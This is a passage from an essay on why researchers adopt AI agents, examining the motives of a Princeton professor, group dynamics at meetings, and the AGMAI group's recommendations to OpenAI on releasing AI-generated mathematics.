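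Postdocs have much less job security. The Institute for Advanced Study's *School of Natural Sciences* page, which covers astrophysics among other fields, lists nine permanent faculty and about fifty postdocs, most of them on three-year terms. If those terms end at an even rate, about 17 postdocs need another job every year. Getting in is also competitive. Across the whole Institute, the permanent faculty, who don't have to compete for a place, choose about 250 visiting scholars a year from more than 1,500 applicants.

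### Five possible motives

A professor at the Institute has a post for life, so his salary is secure, but he may still care a great deal about publishing first and about what a few dozen peers think of him. Such rivalry would give him a reason to adopt agents, but also a reason to keep his methods private. The professor in Princeton did not keep his methods private.

Even without a rival, someone who has spent thirty years learning to solve hard problems may dread a machine that solves them in an evening. Mathematicians have openly admitted to this fear. In August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at a summit at OpenAI's offices. He saw a chance that human expertise in the subject would be "totally lost" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Others at the top of the field are calmer, including Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal and expects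 AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The professor seems to have meant his estimate of 90% as a recommendation, though it would alarm anyone with Litt's fear.

A secure professor might also worry that his postdocs will soon be competing for jobs with people who use agents. He would then teach them to use the tools, pay for their subscriptions and perhaps press hiring committees to judge them fairly. Holding a meeting to show colleagues what agents can do could be part of that effort. But his remark about jobs suggests that this was not his motive, unless he meant employment in general.

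Enthusiasm is a simpler explanation. The professor gave agents access to his email and calendar, where the main benefit is convenience, and he paid for them himself. Other senior scientists are as enthusiastic about agents. Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician on the Harvard panel that Pattison covered in April 2026, said that he had never been addicted to anything, "but I'm addicted to this".

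People may also cite competitiveness because it is a respectable reason for doing something they already want to do. When a colleague asks about the climate, "I have to" sounds better than "I enjoy it." People who use the argument this way would probably take little interest in less harmful ways to stay competitive. This explanation fits those who repeat the professor's argument in its competitive form better than it fits the professor himself, since he said "I don't care," which is about the worst excuse he could have offered.

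One way to separate these motives is to imagine a rule, obeyed by everyone, that stopped all astrophysicists from using agents for a year.

| Main motive | Likely reaction to the rule | Likely behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Accepts it, unless already ahead | Adopts agents and keeps methods private |
| Fear of obsolescence | Feels relieved | Adopts agents anxiously, or avoids them |
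| Postdocs' careers | Accepts it, since their rivals must obey too | Trains postdocs and speaks up for them |
| Enthusiasm | Objects | Adopts agents and recommends them |
| Respectable reason | Objects, and finds another reason | Adopts agents and cites rivals |

Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked the professor anything like this. His behaviour suggests that enthusiasm was his main motive, though he could have had several at once. Someone who took up agents for pleasure may also find later that he can't keep up his new rate of work without them.

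### How a meeting can add to the pressure

Even among people who compete, pressure depends partly on what they believe about each other. The 4gravitons blog post *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* describes a hypothetical AI system that reliably writes papers as good as those of Edward Witten, one of the Institute's most celebrated physicists. Whether other physicists handed their work to the system would depend on whether they felt that employers and funders were measuring them against it. A meeting can quickly change that feeling even if the tools stay the same.

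Kipping was struck to hear people in the room say aloud what he had thought in private. Until then he may have been experiencing what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that their private view is unusual. Everyone in a department might be using an agent and hiding it from the others. Open discussion can replace this with common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it.

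About ten of the thirty people present raised a hand when asked whether they had handed their digital lives to agents. Each of the ten might have guessed beforehand that two or three others had done the same. Afterwards, all thirty knew the number and knew that the others had seen it too. Although the show of hands gave them no new information about how well agents work, a researcher who had hidden her use of agents could now mention it freely, while one who had held back could expect to meet heavy users on the next hiring committee and might worry about looking slow.

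The same vote also showed that about twenty people had not done it, presumably including some of the best programmers in the field. That result is easier to overlook because an unraised hand is ambiguous and could reflect disapproval, embarrassment or a plan to start soon.

There was apparently no vote on the ethical objections. Suppose that 18 of the 30 thought the professor had dismissed concerns about jobs and climate too quickly, but that each would speak up only after hearing two others do so. All 18 would stay silent, and each would conclude that hardly anyone shared their doubts. The meeting would have corrected the false belief that few colleagues rely on agents, but created a false belief that few have ethical objections to them. It is impossible to tell whether this happened in Princeton, but an anonymous paper vote would have prevented it.

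Enthusiasts can also fall silent. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *No. 027*, summarises a complaint by Ran Blekhman, a University of Chicago researcher who shared a *Nature* paper on using AI to make scientific documents interactive. He received hundreds of hostile replies, some demanding that he lose his funding. Blekhman argues that researchers learn from such attacks to stop posting, so the opinions visible in public no longer match what scientists think. Who keeps quiet probably depends on the audience. Online it may be people who like AI, but at a meeting convened by an enthusiast it is more likely to be the doubters.

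David Hogg's paper on why people do astrophysics brought some of the doubters into the open, as the show of hands had done for the users. Sokol reports that about a hundred people emailed Hogg within a few days after it appeared. Some disagreed, but many thanked him for moving the conversation from coffee shops into the literature.

### Pressure elsewhere in astrophysics

Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, the postdoc who compared AI to a wave that drowns anyone who doesn't surf it, also told Sokol that astronomers had "collectively" realised that the tools were about to take over. He was describing a change in what astronomers believed more than a fear of particular rivals. On the Harvard panel, he used the wave to warn that universities could end up teaching a generation "to never learn how to think". Yet he also seemed delighted by the tools. He had used Claude to write a textbook on general relativity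 in about two hours, and was checking it for mistakes.

Rafael Martínez-Galarza of AstroAI was one of the most sceptical people in the group discussion Sokol attended. The next day, in his office, he showed Sokol how he was using Claude to build a model for solar physics, and talked about the outside pressure and the prompts that could replace discussions with students. His silence about the prompts the day before was probably kind, but it left the students with a less accurate idea of what a senior colleague thought. In that discussion, a graduate student had asked whether it was "insane" not to see AI as such a big issue, which suggests the student suspected that nobody else agreed.

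The Flatiron Institute in New York is privately funded, like the Institute in Princeton, but this has not kept its researchers calm. One group there built the agent system Denario, and Hogg works there. After his paper came out, he told Sokol, "Flatiron fell apart". Many of his colleagues cut their estimates of when AI would bring major changes to their science from years to weeks. They worried about the future of astrophysics, which suggests fear of obsolescence more than rivalry between groups.

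At Harvard in April, three professors and one postdoc spoke to an overflowing hall. Matthew Schwartz said he had been telling people that the sky was falling, though he plainly enjoys the tools. Brenner predicted that students would no longer earn doctorates for boring projects that a machine could do faster, and would instead have to ask more important questions. Douglas Finkbeiner, an astronomer on leave to work at Anthropic, argued that science will need more people because every answer raises three more questions. He may be right, but his employer sells the tools. Córdova Rosado, the postdoc, gave the strongest warnings in Pattison's account. That fits the idea that researchers with secure jobs find it easier to enjoy agents, although four speakers are far too few to establish it.

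Surveys don't settle the matter because they mostly cover how often scientists use AI and what for, and seldom why. Junior researchers used AI most in the Italian survey of astronomers, but younger people tend to pick up new software sooner anyway. The MIT survey points more clearly to pressure, because most young mathematicians disliked using AI but most users paid for it themselves. A better survey would ask researchers whether they would stop using AI if everyone else did, and compare the answers of people with and without tenure.

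The thirty people in Princeton can't replace such a survey. They had chosen to spend part of a day discussing AI, several had made their names by writing large programs, and one man is our only source for their reactions. Their field is also unusual, since Sokol points out that astrophysics already consists mostly of data science and mathematics, so many of its most attractive problems may be easy for language models. A historian who works from uncatalogued letters would gain less from an agent and have less reason to fear colleagues who use one. 4gravitons expects adoption to be uneven even within theoretical physics, with some subfields forbidding AI content.

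### The group that advised OpenAI

In September 2026 the Institute began hosting AGMAI, a group of senior researchers who used their security differently. OpenAI had announced that a new internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. According to the group's own account, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. Its nine unpaid members include Witten, who belongs to the same School as the Institute's astrophysicists, and Camillo De Lellis, also of the Institute.

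AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published eight days after the announcement, it asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It said that companies that released such results anyway should publish the prompts and estimated costs, state how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve, and help pay for the work of understanding the proofs.

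OpenAI followed some of this advice. When it released its results on 6 October, it said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's recommendations. But it put the results in its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, although the group had asked for one that no AI company controls. OpenAI said it was still looking at community-run alternatives.

Even these researchers felt pressure. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Martin Hairer argues that turning OpenAI down would have let the company portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". He holds chairs in Lausanne and London and has little to fear for his own career, so his concern was for the standing of his profession. He accepts that companies may ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied that OpenAI could easily have hired academics to help it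 meet scholarly standards if it had wanted to, and that mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves.

The group was advising companies on how to publish, not scientists on whether to use agents, so its members could agree with much of what the professor said about the tools. But they treated the harm to other people as something to reduce. Other mathematicians have addressed adoption directly in the Leiden Declaration, which states that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt" AI in their research (quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026).

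A meeting at Harvard in October is the closest comparison to the one in Princeton because it was about the same size. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry spent two days in working groups and then published their conclusions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges universities to change what they reward and to give priority to training and funding young mathematicians. The participants recommended these changes while acknowledging that they might temporarily mean more work for established faculty. The report also invites comments from anyone who disagrees.
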